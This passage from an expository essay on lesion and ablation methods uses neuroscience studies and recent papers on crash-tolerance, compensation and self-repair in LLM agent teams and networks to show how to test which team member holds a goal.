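The researchers trained rats to press a lever twice for water. To succeed, a rat had to space the presses within 20 percent of a target interval, usually 700 milliseconds. Each rat developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the motor cortex of five trained rats, on the side opposite the preferred paw. The rats' success rate dropped sharply and their movements lost their usual form. In five other rats, the researchers used light to activate neurons in the motor cortex as the animal made its first press. Pulses as short as 50 milliseconds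 also disrupted the skill.

The same laboratory had already destroyed the motor cortex in trained rats, and those rats performed normally when first retested 5 to 10 days later, even though the destroyed area was larger than the area the drug silenced. Someone who had seen only the drug results would probably conclude that the motor cortex produces the timed presses. One rat went through both procedures. It did badly on the weakest dose of muscimol, then pressed the lever as well as ever ten days after losing its motor cortex.

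Otchy and colleagues found the same pattern in zebra finches, whose males learn a courtship song and then repeat it almost unchanged. A small brain area called Nif sends excitatory signals to another called HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song. Silencing Nif on both sides with a drug in five birds reduced their songs to something like the babbling of young finches or the song of adults that have lost HVC. The same dose injected slightly closer to HVC had no effect, so the drug had not caused the change by leaking into HVC. In five other birds, the researchers destroyed Nif completely on both sides. Those birds did not sing on the first day, but when they resumed two days after surgery, their songs were close to normal.

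To see what happened in between, the researchers implanted electrodes in 11 birds, destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current, and recorded from HVC on that side. The main analysis uses the four birds in which the current destroyed more than 80 percent of Nif. Spontaneous activity in HVC fell steeply at once, then recovered with a time constant of 3.4 hours, give or take 1.5. If the recovery was exponential, about 63 percent of the lost activity had returned after 3.4 hours and about 95 percent after ten. The birds sang again after little more than an hour, and some of those first songs were badly degraded. By the second day the songs had reliably returned to their earlier form. The pattern of HVC activity during song took until the third day to come within the range of normal drift.

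HVC's activity during song changed more in birds in which the current had destroyed more of Nif. This suggests that the loss of input from Nif, rather than the electric current itself, disrupted HVC.

A simulation showed how HVC might recover without relearning anything. It modelled HVC as a chain of 80 groups of 15 neurons. Each group excites the next, and every neuron also receives input from Nif. To use made-up numbers, suppose a neuron fires when its input reaches 10, and gets 8 from the previous group and 3 from Nif. Without Nif it gets only 8 and stays silent, and if enough of its neighbours do the same, the song stops partway. Real neurons tend to readjust their excitability when their activity falls. If this one lowers its threshold to 7, an input of 8 is enough to make it fire. In the simulation, removing Nif made activity travel more slowly along the chain and often stop early,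 and the readjustment reversed both effects. The birds' songs also slowed and broke off early after the lesion, then recovered. The researchers acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same result.

The other possibility is that the animals had relearned their skills with their remaining tissue. The choice of skills was meant to rule this out. An injured rat will practise walking and reaching on its own, but it can't practise timed lever presses without a lever. The rats had no practice between surgery and their first test, and the birds with Nif destroyed on both sides did not sing until their songs were close to normal. Each animal also recovered its own earlier version of the skill, which relearning would be unlikely to reproduce. The birds in the recording experiment did sing while they recovered, so the case against relearning depends on the other animals.

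Otchy and colleagues call an area *permissive* for a behaviour if the behaviour currently depends on the area's activity but gets no essential information from it. An *instructive* area supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. They think Nif and the motor cortex are permissive for performing these skills, though each is needed to learn them.

The distinction is useful for the warehouse, but it does not quite match the one between a relay and a member that holds the target. An orchestrator whose morning message only prompts the workers to start is permissive. An orchestrator that forwards the evening count is instructive, because the ordering worker needs the count, but it may still be only a relay with no target of its own.

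### What a crash does to a team of agents

Losing the orchestrator could disable the warehouse workers in several ways. If the ordering worker has instructions to act when a message arrives, it waits indefinitely. Or it may go ahead without the count and guess. The counting worker may send its figure, get no acknowledgement, and keep resending it until it runs out of steps. None of these failures changes any worker's goal, if it has one.

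Laws and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *PANDA*, show how complete such a failure can be. They built a system for running teams of agents, designed on the assumption that members will crash, and compared it with three existing systems that have only limited ways of handling crashes. Each system had ten workers running on GPT-5.4-mini, which answered questions that required facts from two Wikipedia pages. In the crash test, at least one agent stopped working during every task. The scores below come from runs in which every worker could search all of Wikipedia. They measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one, from 0 to 100.

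| System | Wiring | Score, no crash | Tasks completed with a crash | Score with a crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magentic-One | Orchestrator at the hub | 48.5 | 0% | 0 |
| AgentNet | Chain | 77.3 | 0% | 0 |
| Internet of Agents | Tree | 81.3 | 0% | 0 |
| PANDA | Orchestrator at the hub | 74.1 | 100% | 72.3 |
| PANDA | Chain | 75.5 | 100% | 68.2 |
| PANDA | Every member linked | 79.4 | 100% | 71.8 |

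The first three systems produced no answers at all. The crashed agent was not necessarily the leader, and every other worker could search the same pages, so it would be absurd to conclude that the ability to answer questions had been in the crashed agent. In PANDA, agents regularly check that others are responding. When one stops, the system gives its unfinished work to another agent with the same capability and keeps what the team has already done. PANDA differs from the other systems in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of crash handling, though it is hard to see what else would take a team's score from 81 to zero.

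In a second test, one agent stayed in place but always returned an irrelevant search result. Magentic-One scored 52.3, about the same as with no fault. The two tests are not perfectly matched, since the crash test could disable several agents in one task, but the contrast suggests that Magentic-One could cope with losing an agent's contribution but not with the agent suddenly disappearing. Each agent's contribution mattered a great deal when Laws and Nita-Rotaru gave half the workers one half of Wikipedia and the remaining workers the other half. In that setup, the same fault lowered Magentic-One's score from 30.0 to 6.8.

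### Losing a leader and never having one

In a team built without an orchestrator, the workers don't wait for one. Comparing that team with one that has just lost its orchestrator should therefore show how much of the decline after the removal comes from the workers' dependence on the missing orchestrator.

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) supplies one side of such a comparison. Groups of agents shared a stock of fish for up to six rounds. In each round, every agent privately chose how much to catch. The remaining fish then multiplied by a random factor between one and three, up to a fixed limit, and the agents discussed what to do next. The run ended if the stock fell too low. In some groups, four of the eight agents proposed policies, and the others elected one of these four as leader each round. Other groups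 had a fixed leader or no leader.

Pooling all the models and settings, the researchers report that groups with elected leaders caught 55.4 percent more fish in total than leaderless groups and survived 128.6 percent longer. The averages combine models with very different results. These are the results for groups of eight instructed to be honest.

| Model | Rounds survived, elected leader | Rounds survived, no leader | Total catch, elected leader | Total catch, no leader |
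| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 4.47 | 1.90 | 179 | 118 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.40 | 3.50 | 178 | 153 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.73 | 5.90 | 213 | 114 |

Leaderless groups running on Gemini 2.5 Flash kept their fishery going as long as groups with leaders, but caught only about half as much. Every leaderless group of twenty GPT-4.1 agents collapsed in the first round. Whether a group can sustain an outcome without a leader evidently depends on the model, the group's size and the outcome.

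None of these groups lost a leader partway through, so the figures do not show what removing one would do. The groups also differed in personality as well as leadership. The candidates' assigned personalities ranged from altruistic to competitive, while the members of leaderless groups all had neutral ones.

For the warehouse, an investigator could run both sides of the comparison. Write P(full) for the persistence of the original team, P(cut) for the team whose orchestrator has just gone, and P(built) for a team of four workers designed to run without one. The loss then splits into two parts:

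P(full) − P(cut) = [P(full) − P(built)] + [P(built) − P(cut)]

The first bracket is what having an orchestrator adds. The second is the extra harm from removing one that the workers were set up to rely on. The original team scored 0.90 and the cut team 0.10, a loss of 0.80. If the purpose-built team scored 0.60 (an invented figure), only 0.30 of that loss would reflect what the orchestrator adds. The other 0.50 would come from how the workers handle its absence.

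The workers in the purpose-built team have to exchange messages directly, but the investigator must not tell any of them to keep the stock at 50 unless the original instructions did, because that would supply the target the test is meant to detect. With this precaution, a score of 0.60 would also be evidence that the workers, or some record they use, already had the target. A low score would be harder to interpret, since the workers might lack the target or might coordinate badly.

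### Three checks on the remaining members

The investigator should first test each remaining member alone on its own job, because this check takes the least effort. Each worker keeps the memory and unanswered messages it had after the deletion, and the investigator supplies the input it needs by hand. The counting worker gets shelves holding 30 units, the booking worker gets a delivery, and the ordering worker gets a request to buy 20 units. The investigator then compares each worker's score with its score from before the deletion, and gives the same test to a fresh copy of the worker. If the fresh copy succeeds and the original fails, the worker has the ability but is stuck, perhaps in a loop of retries. SM's case is a reason to make these jobs as hard as the ones in the warehouse, since a worker may handle a simple request but fail on a realistic one.

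A further test is to give the ordering worker a count of 30 and no instruction about how much to buy. If it orders 20, it can aim for 50 without the orchestrator, and its failure in the team needs another explanation, such as that the count never reached it.

Next, the investigator lets the group settle and tests it again. Neurons readjust by themselves, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed while its agents work. A team's memories, messages and surrounding software can still change, for example when a time limit ends a wait. If none of these can change, waiting will not help. The investigator should also wait longer than every time limit in the system. In the crash test, Magentic-One and AgentNet failed within 16 seconds on average, while Internet of Agents took between 100 and 123 seconds because it could not detect a crash until a piece of work timed out.

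The workers should get no practice during the settling period, for the same reason that the rats had no lever. The investigator can hold the stock at 50 by hand until the period ends and only then break the 20 units. The investigator should test separate copies of the team after one, ten and thirty days, so that no test serves as practice for a later one.

The last check compares sudden with gradual removal. Finger and colleagues report that von Monakow based his theory mostly on strokes and wounds, because signs of diaschisis are strongest after sudden damage and usually absent with slow-growing tumours. In one copy of the warehouse, the orchestrator disappears overnight. In another, it handles fewer messages each day for ten days, while the workers learn that it is leaving and whom to contact instead. The same breakage then occurs in both copies after the same delay.

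If the orchestrator leaves gradually, it may pass on its target before it goes, which can invalidate the test. Laws and Nita-Rotaru describe a safeguard in which an orchestrator regularly saves its plan and progress to another agent, so that a successor can continue the task. This makes a team more reliable, but here it could give the target of 50 to an agent that didn't have it before. The investigator should search the message log for any such transfer.

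| Result | Explanation it favours |
| --- | --- |
| Workers fail their own jobs even with the right inputs | The removal disabled them, so the team's failure says little about the target |
| Workers succeed alone but the team fails | The team lacks messages, coordination or a target |
| The team fails at first and recovers after settling, without practice | The disruption was temporary, or other members took over |
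| Sudden removal stops the return to 50 and gradual removal does not | The abruptness did the harm, or the workers had time to take over |
| The team fails after every kind of removal, though each worker succeeds alone | The team has a lasting need for something the orchestrator supplied, which may or may not be the target |

A failure to recover does not rule out diaschisis. SM's diaschisis has lasted for decades, and von Monakow allowed that the effect could persist indefinitely. A worker with no time limit can also wait indefinitely, so individual workers still need to be tested even when the team never improves.

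Recovery is ambiguous too, as it was with Dalton's pigeons. The workers may have resumed jobs they could always do, or they may have compensated by taking over the orchestrator's job. Carrera and Tononi warn that these explanations are hard to separate in patients, because the brain probably begins to reorganize immediately or very soon after an injury. Von Monakow doubted that takeover was common, since he could not see how a brain area could acquire a new function without seriously harming its own. That argument is much weaker for agents, which often run on the same model and can swap roles when their instructions change. The message log gives some evidence of which explanation is right. If the ordering worker recovers by doing what it did before, temporary disruption is the better explanation, but if it has started assigning work to the others, it has probably taken over part of the orchestrator's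 job.

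## Checking whether other members covered the loss

Removing a member sometimes changes almost nothing. Suppose the investigator deletes the orchestrator, breaks 20 units, and finds that the stock still returns to 50 in 35 of 40 trials, compared with 36 for the full team. If another worker filled in for the orchestrator, the small drop reflects how well the team coped with the loss and is poor evidence of what the orchestrator used to do. Concluding that the orchestrator never mattered, or that the goal was spread across the team all along, requires assuming that the other workers carried on as before.

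*Compensation* means that other parts make up for a removed part, so the removed part seems to have mattered less than it did. The earlier warehouse calculation, in which a recovery lowered the probability that the orchestrator held the target from 50 to 33 percent, mostly left this out. Suppose the workers are good at covering for the orchestrator, so the stock has a 0.40 chance of recovering whether the orchestrator held the target or was only a relay. A recovery then leaves the probability at 50 percent, so the investigator learns nothing from it about where the target was held.

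*Compositional RL* (Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2026) uses leave-one-out comparisons to measure what a language model adds to a team, and describes a model with a value near zero as redundant. That is accurate if it means that the team can do without this model while it still has all the others. But the model may have been doing a good deal of work, and the team may need it if another model is removed.

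### Removing two members at once

Take a team with two members, A and B, who can do much of each other's work. The numbers are invented.

| Members removed | Team's score | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 0 |
| A | 98 | 2 |
| B | 98 | 2 |
| A and B | 20 | 80 |

An investigator who removes one member at a time finds two small losses and may decide that neither A nor B matters much. The joint removal shows that the team depends heavily on having at least one of them. To see this from B's side, compare B's effect before and after A is gone:

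effect of B with A present = 100 − 98 = 2

effect of B with A gone = (score without A) − (score without A and B) = 98 − 20 = 78

Removing B causes a loss 76 points larger when A is already gone. Subtracting the two separate losses from the joint loss gives the same figure, 80 − 2 − 2 = 76, so the order of removal doesn't matter. A large positive number means that each member can cover for the other, but the investigator can't tell from it whether both were working beforehand or one was idle.

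A single score for each member doesn't show how much that member's effect depends on who else is in the team. The usual choice for a fair score is the Shapley value, which averages a member's effect over every order in which the team could have come together. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Skill Worth?*, use a version of it to value the separate parts of an agent's written instructions, and explain that it splits the credit between parts that duplicate each other. In the example, A adds 78 points if it joins before B and 2 if it joins after, so its Shapley value is 40, as is B's. The two values add up to the 80 points that the pair contributes, but A never adds 40 points in any actual team. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) includes a proof that one fixed number per agent can describe what each contributes only when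 the agents do not interact.

Removing pairs can still miss cases where three or more members can cover for one another. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three agents that all give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Deleting one or two of them leaves the score unchanged, but deleting all three lowers it by 14.

Feng and colleagues remove only one model at a time because the number of combinations doubles with each extra member. A five-agent warehouse has only 32 combinations, counting the full team and the empty one. Testing them all at forty disturbed trials each would take 1,280 trials.

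A large loss after a joint removal needs the same checks as any other loss. Li and colleagues point out that when a surviving part depends on a deleted one, the drop in score measures breakage rather than what the deleted part contributed. Deleting A and B together might have left the other members unable to work, as in diaschisis. The investigator should therefore also remove a different, matched pair as a control.

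### Dormant backups in a language model

Researchers have studied compensation most closely inside single neural networks, where they call it *self-repair*. When they remove one component, later ones partly restore the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) returns to a well-known case in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given the words "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had traced much of this ability to three attention heads, which they called name movers. Attention heads are small units that carry information from earlier words to the current one. Wang and colleagues also identified eight backup heads that compensate when the name movers are removed.

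McGrath and colleagues then found similar compensation between whole layers of a larger model and named it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda later traced some compensation to a step that rescales the network's signals, and some to neurons that normally counteract an earlier component. They concluded that the process was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

Gong and colleagues measured the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" as the margin between the two names' scores before the model converts them into probabilities. In the intact model, the margin was 2.57. Removing all three name movers lowered it only to 2.29, because the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their outputs from the intact model, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together lowered the margin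 by 1.9 times the sum of the drops from removing each group separately.

The researchers' method, conditional co-ablation, looks for backups by making the same comparison as in the example of A and B. For each head, they calculate

growth = size of the head's effect with the name movers removed − size of its effect with them present

where the size of an effect is how far removing the head shifts the model's output. A dormant backup has little effect at first and a large effect later, so its growth is high. An irrelevant head has little effect either way. A head that always matters equally also has zero growth, which is right, because it isn't covering for anything.

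Gong and colleagues used this score to rank 141 heads. A backup outranked a head that was not a backup about 94 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. When they ranked heads by removing them one at a time from the intact model, the figure was 60 percent. They also prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part when each part is examined only in the intact model. To check that the backups were responding to the loss of the name movers and not to damage in general, they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar harm. The success rate fell to about 40 percent.

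The model's weights stayed fixed between measurements, so the ability to compensate must have existed before the removal. In the warehouse, an investigator can make the same comparison by deleting each worker twice, once from the full team and once from a team that has already lost its orchestrator. If deleting a worker has a much larger effect when the orchestrator is already gone, that worker may be a backup.

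### Opponents that ease off

A team can also seem to compensate when no member has started doing anything new. Suppose the orchestrator adds 10 units to each day's order, and the ordering worker always cuts 30 percent of that addition because it has found these requests too high, leaving a net addition of 7. Deleting the orchestrator lowers the order by 7 units rather than 10, because the worker's cut disappears too. An investigator who knew that the orchestrator had been adding 10 might think that another member had made up the other 3.

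In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied self-repair in language models. They gave four models statements to judge as true or false, and paired each true statement with a false version that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. They varied the core's signal by degrees rather than simply deleting it. A dose of +1 leaves the signal unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it halfway between its values for the two versions, so it carries no information about which is true, and a dose of −1 gives it the value for the opposite version.

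For each later component, they measured its contribution E to the correct verdict at each dose. Between −1 and +1, the contributions were close to a straight line:

E = own + γ × dose

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. A component with a negative γ is a *counterweight*. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that own is 1 and γ is −3. With the core intact, the component contributes 1 − 3 = −2, so it works against the correct verdict. It contributes 1 when the signal is removed and 4 when the signal is reversed. Someone who measured only the intact and removed states would see a rise of 3 and might report that a backup had switched on, even though the component followed the same rule throughout.

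If a component switches on after a loss, its contribution should stay flat until the signal falls to some level and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to results at three doses and used them to predict the results at two doses in between, with a typical error of about 9 percent of the range over which a component's contribution varied. Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 followed the law with a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the core's signal. These proportions do not describe a whole model, because the researchers had chosen components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

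The dose scale also shows that deleting a neuron is not always neutral. Suppose a core neuron has an activity of 4 for the true version of a statement and 2 for the false one, so the midpoint is 3. Setting the neuron to zero puts it three times as far below the midpoint as the false version would, a dose of −3. The deletion therefore acts as an exaggerated signal that the statement is false. Something similar could happen in the warehouse if the ordering worker treated a missing stock count as zero and ordered 50 units.

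Ahmad and colleagues and Gong and colleagues disagree about a circuit in GPT-2 small. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test followed the straight-line law, all as counterweights, and concluded that the reported backup is the release of opposition that was already active. The figures from Gong and colleagues partly support this, since the eight backups together already contributed 0.57 before the name movers were removed, so they were not idle as a group. But most of the evidence for the law comes from one true-or-false task, read at a single word, so it does not rule out components that really do switch on in other tasks. On either account, the capacity to compensate existed before the removal.

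Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured released opposition and other responses separately. They again used the task with Mary and John, and divided the outcome of a removal as follows:

harm to the output = contribution removed − opposition released − response of the other components − effect of final rescaling

Removing ten of the heads that supply the right name in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, led the rest of the network to restore 0.97 points of the margin. Heads that normally oppose the answer contributed 0.32 of this by opposing it less, other components contributed 0.51, and final rescaling contributed the remaining 0.14. Release is therefore only part of the explanation. The contribution from other components includes both gradual and sudden responses, so these figures don't show whether backups switch on.

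Compensation also depended on the model's size. After a removal worth 0.5 points, a model with 410 million parameters restored about 0.55, slightly more than it lost. A model with 12 billion parameters, trained on the same data, still had about 0.38 of the loss at its output. We don't know whether teams of agents follow this pattern, but an investigator who replaces the model behind a team should repeat the removal test.

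Some components may compensate a good deal even when the total response is small, because others push the opposite way. With a somewhat larger removal, the attention heads in the 12-billion-parameter model contributed only 0.07 net to repair, but holding the main responders at their earlier outputs increased the harm by about 0.30.

### A second removal that restores the first loss

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) studied a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections, small enough to examine in full. An evolutionary procedure had shaped it to play *Space Invaders*, and it scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play. The researchers removed each neuron and connection in turn and ran 512 trials of 16 games for each removal.

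Removing neuron 0 had little effect, but cutting only its connection to itself did more harm than any other single removal. This is puzzling at first, because removing the neuron also removes that connection, along with ten others.

Neuron 0 stands for the action "do nothing". An input neuron, labelled −4, excites neuron 0, while neuron 0's connection to itself inhibits it so that other actions can be selected.

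| What the researchers cut | What happens to "do nothing" | Effect on play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The self-connection | It wins too often, and the player stops acting | Severe loss |
| The input from neuron −4 | It stays low | Little change |
| Both connections | It stays low | Play recovers |
| All of neuron 0 | It can no longer win | Little change |

A second lesion can restore a function that an earlier one removed, as in the Sprague effect, first demonstrated in cats. *Paradoxical lesions, plasticity and active inference* (Sajid, Parr and colleagues, 2020) cites a rare human case. Damage to the right parietal lobe had caused a patient to neglect things on the left, and later damage to an eye-movement area in the left frontal lobe reversed the neglect.

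Sajid and colleagues describe two possible explanations. The second lesion may remove something that was suppressing the surviving tissue, or it may set off a new period of learning near the original damage. Fakhar and Hilgetag's game-playing network could not learn during the tests because its connections were fixed, so their result shows that removing a competing influence can be enough without new learning.

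To explore the other explanation, Sajid and colleagues simulated a brain that hears words and repeats them. Without damage, it was right 95 percent of the time. Weakening the connections between regions at the start reduced accuracy to 62 percent. When the researchers also mildly damaged connections within a region after 20 trials, accuracy reached 84.5 percent, because the second lesion increased learning in the connections damaged first. A severe second lesion instead reduced accuracy to 34 percent. The simulation shows how relearning could produce the effect, but the researchers do not claim it describes what happened in any particular patient.

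The Sprague effect could also appear in a team of agents. Suppose the ordering worker can read the stock count itself and aims for 50, but the booking worker cancels every delivery that the orchestrator has not approved. Deleting the orchestrator stops all deliveries, so the stock stays at 30 after a breakage. If the investigator then deletes the booking worker, goods arrive again and the stock returns to 50, because the ordering worker had the target throughout. A recovery after a second deletion is good evidence that whatever guides the team toward 50 survived the first.

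Fakhar and Hilgetag also removed around 70,000 different combinations of parts and used the results to estimate Shapley values. Neuron 0 now ranked as the most influential, mainly because of its connection to itself. The values helped the researchers find the neurons involved, but they understood the mechanism only after examining those neurons' activity. They recommend using single removals to test a specific hypothesis rather than to map functions onto parts. For the warehouse, a suitable hypothesis would be that the booking worker blocks deliveries when the orchestrator is missing.

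### Agents that take over a job

Language-model agents can reassign work among themselves, so a member may start doing a job only after the member that used to do it is gone. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) observed some of this behavior without prompting for it. Groups of seven different language models discussed a project, such as a food-delivery app, with an eighth member that always crashed. The instructions gave each agent its own name and the others' names, but no roles and no advice about failures.

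In 21 runs of the basic version, El Kandoussi counted 13 responses to the crashed member, spread over six runs. In eight, an agent only noted the absence; in two, an agent took over the missing member's task; and in three, an agent reassigned its work. El Kandoussi found no such responses when agents worked alone or when their instructions did not mention the other members. The crashed member had never done any work, so the agents were not replacing an established colleague. The study did not measure whether their efforts improved the project. It shows that agents sometimes take over without being told to, but not that a team will reliably do so.

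In other experiments, the researchers arrange a substitute. Whenever they deleted a specialist from *PublicAgent*, the data-analysis team, the orchestrator took over its job. Each comparison was therefore between the specialist and the orchestrator in the same role. The table gives the share of 50 questions on which judges preferred the full team's report, with ties counting as half.

| Specialist deleted | Quality judged | GPT-4o mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
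| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report writer | Factual consistency | 44% | 96% |
| Report writer | Coherence | 46% | 100% |
| Data analyst | Factual consistency | 42% | 96% |
| Data analyst | Completeness | 88% | 96% |

A figure near 50 percent means the orchestrator did about as well as the specialist. With 50 questions, the standard error at that level is about seven points, so the three lower figures for GPT-4o mini are all compatible with a tie. Its orchestrator seems to have substituted well for the report writer on these two measures. It also matched the analyst on consistency, but its reports were much less complete. The GPT-OSS-120B team produced better reports overall, yet its orchestrator was a poor substitute for either specialist.

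The researchers concluded that the specialists were not redundant, because deleting different ones led to different kinds of failure. The team often produced nothing useful without the discovery or analysis agent, and usually produced a weaker report without the report or intent agent. This is reasonable evidence that the specialists' jobs differ. But the low figures for GPT-4o mini show that the orchestrator could sometimes do a specialist's job about as well, and deleting one specialist at a time cannot show whether two of them cover for each other.

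*Transforming Monolithic Foundation Models into Embodied Multi-Agent Architectures for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) reports a similar test on a team of agents that controls a robot. The researchers removed one agent at a time and gave a minimal version of its job to another agent, the Assigner. The success rate fell from 0.68 to 0.45 without the planning agent, and to between 0.58 and 0.61 without each of the others they tested. They describe each agent's capability as irreplaceable, but the team still succeeded about two-thirds as often when only a short prompt replaced the planner.

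To find out how much a substitute is covering, an investigator can run the removal with substitution allowed and again with it blocked. In the warehouse, the stock returned to 50 in 35 of 40 trials after the orchestrator's deletion, a persistence of 0.875. Suppose the log shows that the ordering worker has begun telling the others what to do. The investigator repeats the trials but limits that worker to the kinds of action it took before the deletion, and the stock now returns in only 7 of 40, or 0.175. The fall from 0.90 then has two parts:

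loss with substitution blocked = loss that was visible + loss that the worker covered

0.725 = 0.025 + 0.70

Before relying on the 0.70 figure, the investigator should impose the same limits on the ordering worker in the full team. If persistence also falls there, the limits reduce it even when no member is removed.

### Whether the target was there before the removal

Suppose the ordering worker starts steering the stock to 50 after the orchestrator is deleted. It may have held that target all along, copied it from someone else, or worked it out from past events. In GPT-2 small, whatever compensated for the name movers had to be in the fixed weights already, but a worker can pick up a target at any time through its memory or messages.

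To copy a target, a worker must read something that contains it. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) formalizes a related point: if an agent's message never enters what a later agent observes, deleting the first agent does not change the later agent's observations. The investigator therefore needs a record of everything each worker actually read, including shared files, and of what the others sent. The investigator also needs a complete copy of each worker, including its instructions and memory, saved just before the deletion.

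The investigator can then repeat the earlier test on the saved ordering worker, giving it a count of 30 and no instruction about how much to buy. The investigator gives the same test to a second copy whose memory has been erased but which still has its original instructions.

| How the worker came to have the target | What the earlier records contain | How the two copies respond |
| --- | --- | --- |
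| It had the target from the start | The number 50 in its original instructions | Both order 20 |
| It copied the target during normal work | A message or file with the number 50, which it read and remembered | Only the copy with its memory orders 20 |
| It copied the target after the deletion | The number 50 somewhere in the team, but in nothing the worker had read | Neither reliably orders 20 |
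| It worked the target out from past events | A history of counts near 50, with no stated target | The copy with its memory may order 20 if it has seen the history |

If the worker copied the target during normal work, it already had the number when the orchestrator disappeared, but the orchestrator may have supplied it. If so, the team's recovery is not evidence against the claim that the orchestrator set the target. Investigators can settle this by checking the log to see who first sent the number to whom.

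A copy that has seen the history is harder to interpret, because a language model may infer the target only when asked. To test for this, the investigator can change the remembered counts to cluster around 65. If the worker now orders 35 units instead of 20, it is probably inferring the target from the history. Before the deletion, it had the information needed to find the target, but that information may not have been guiding its orders. By the earlier definition, a member holds a target only if something in it represents the target and guides what it does. The investigator can look for evidence of this guidance in the full team's logs. If the ordering worker always bought exactly what the orchestrator requested, even when the request would have taken the stock well away from 50, it was following requests then, and any target it had was dormant.

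## Choosing how to take an orchestrator out of a team

All the checks so far begin by deleting the orchestrator, which removes everything it did at once, much as a stroke damages neighbouring brain areas together. Investigators can also intervene more selectively, and their choice of method can change the result. In one set of experiments, teams seemed to depend heavily on their leader when researchers deleted agents, but about equally on all members when researchers gave the agents a different model instead.

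### What goes with the orchestrator

*Magentic-One* (2024) introduced the system of the same name, which later failed Laws and Nita-Rotaru's crash test. The system's orchestrator writes a plan, chooses which agent acts next and tells that agent what to do. It records the plan and the team's progress in two ledgers. It also counts how long the team has been stuck, and when the count exceeds two, it works out what went wrong and revises the plan. Once it judges the task complete, or the team reaches a limit, it reads the whole transcript and writes the final answer.

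Deleting an orchestrator like this from the warehouse would remove at least five things.

| What the orchestrator supplies | Its form in the warehouse | How to remove it alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task text | The sentence "keep the stock at 50" | Delete that sentence and keep the other instructions |
| Message routing | Passing the evening count to the ordering worker | Let the workers send their messages to one another directly |
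| Memory | A record of earlier counts and orders | Erase the record every night |
| Assembly of the answer | Combining the workers' reports into one order | Have a program pass on the reports uncombined |
| Stopping rule | Deciding when the day's discussion ends and the order goes out | End the discussion after a fixed number of messages |

Designers often build these functions as separate parts, which makes the job easier. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a mathematical research team that keeps its task ledger outside the agents' conversations. The ledger lists each task's number, description, owner and status, and the orchestrator consults it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a research system whose lead agent saves its plan to an external memory because the software cuts off conversations longer than 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Deleting either orchestrator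 could leave its records behind, along with any target written in them.

Routing can also be separate from management. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes teams that have shared tasks and messages between agents as well as central management, so an investigator may be able to remove the manager and keep the rest. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes a team that works out value-added tax, in which the orchestrator is an ordinary program. It sends out subtasks in a fixed order, checks the results and retries failures without calling a language model. Deleting it would stop the team, even though it only schedules and checks the work.

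The orchestrator may also be the only member that can deliver the team's answer. In the centralized teams that Laws and Nita-Rotaru built, the orchestrator receives tasks and returns answers, while in their fully linked teams any member can do both. If someone removes the orchestrator from a centralized team, a worker that has found the answer may have nowhere to send it.

The investigator can start with the complete orchestrator and remove one function at a time, or start with a language model told only to pass on messages and add the functions back one at a time. Doing both is worthwhile because functions can cover for each other, just as agents can. An orchestrator that remembers months of counts near 50 might keep aiming for 50 after it loses the sentence containing that instruction. If so, removing either the sentence or the memory alone would have little effect, but removing both would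 stop the recovery.

The orchestrator that Lu and colleagues used has separate prompts for planning, guiding each worker, deciding when to stop and writing the answer. If the software can't read the orchestrator's plan, it substitutes a generic one with a subtask for every worker. An investigator could force this existing fallback every time, which would remove the orchestrator's planning and leave its other functions alone.

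*Magentic-One* reports an experiment partway between removing one of the orchestrator's functions and removing them all. The researchers replaced the orchestrator with a simple one that only chose which agent should speak next. The team, which ran on GPT-4o, lost its ledgers, planning, loop checks and explicit instructions. Its performance on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, files and code, fell by 31 percent. Removing a worker instead lowered performance by 21 to 39 percent, depending on the worker. So when a simple orchestrator remained, losing the full one reduced performance about as much as losing a worker. The figures for the workers probably understate their contributions, because the remaining agents sometimes found a way around the loss. For example, when the agents that wrote and ran code were missing, the file reader read a program and predicted its output.

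### Four interventions on the same teams

Lu and colleagues made a much broader comparison, building teams in all four wirings (independent, decentralized, centralized and hybrid) and changing the members in four ways.

Deletion removes the agent. Imagined removal leaves the agent in place and has another language model read the transcripts and predict whether the team would have succeeded without it. Model replacement keeps the agent's role, instructions, tools and links, but changes the model that runs it, here from GPT-5.4 to GPT-OSS-120B. Prompt optimization keeps the model and uses a program called GEPA to rewrite the instructions to raise the team's score.

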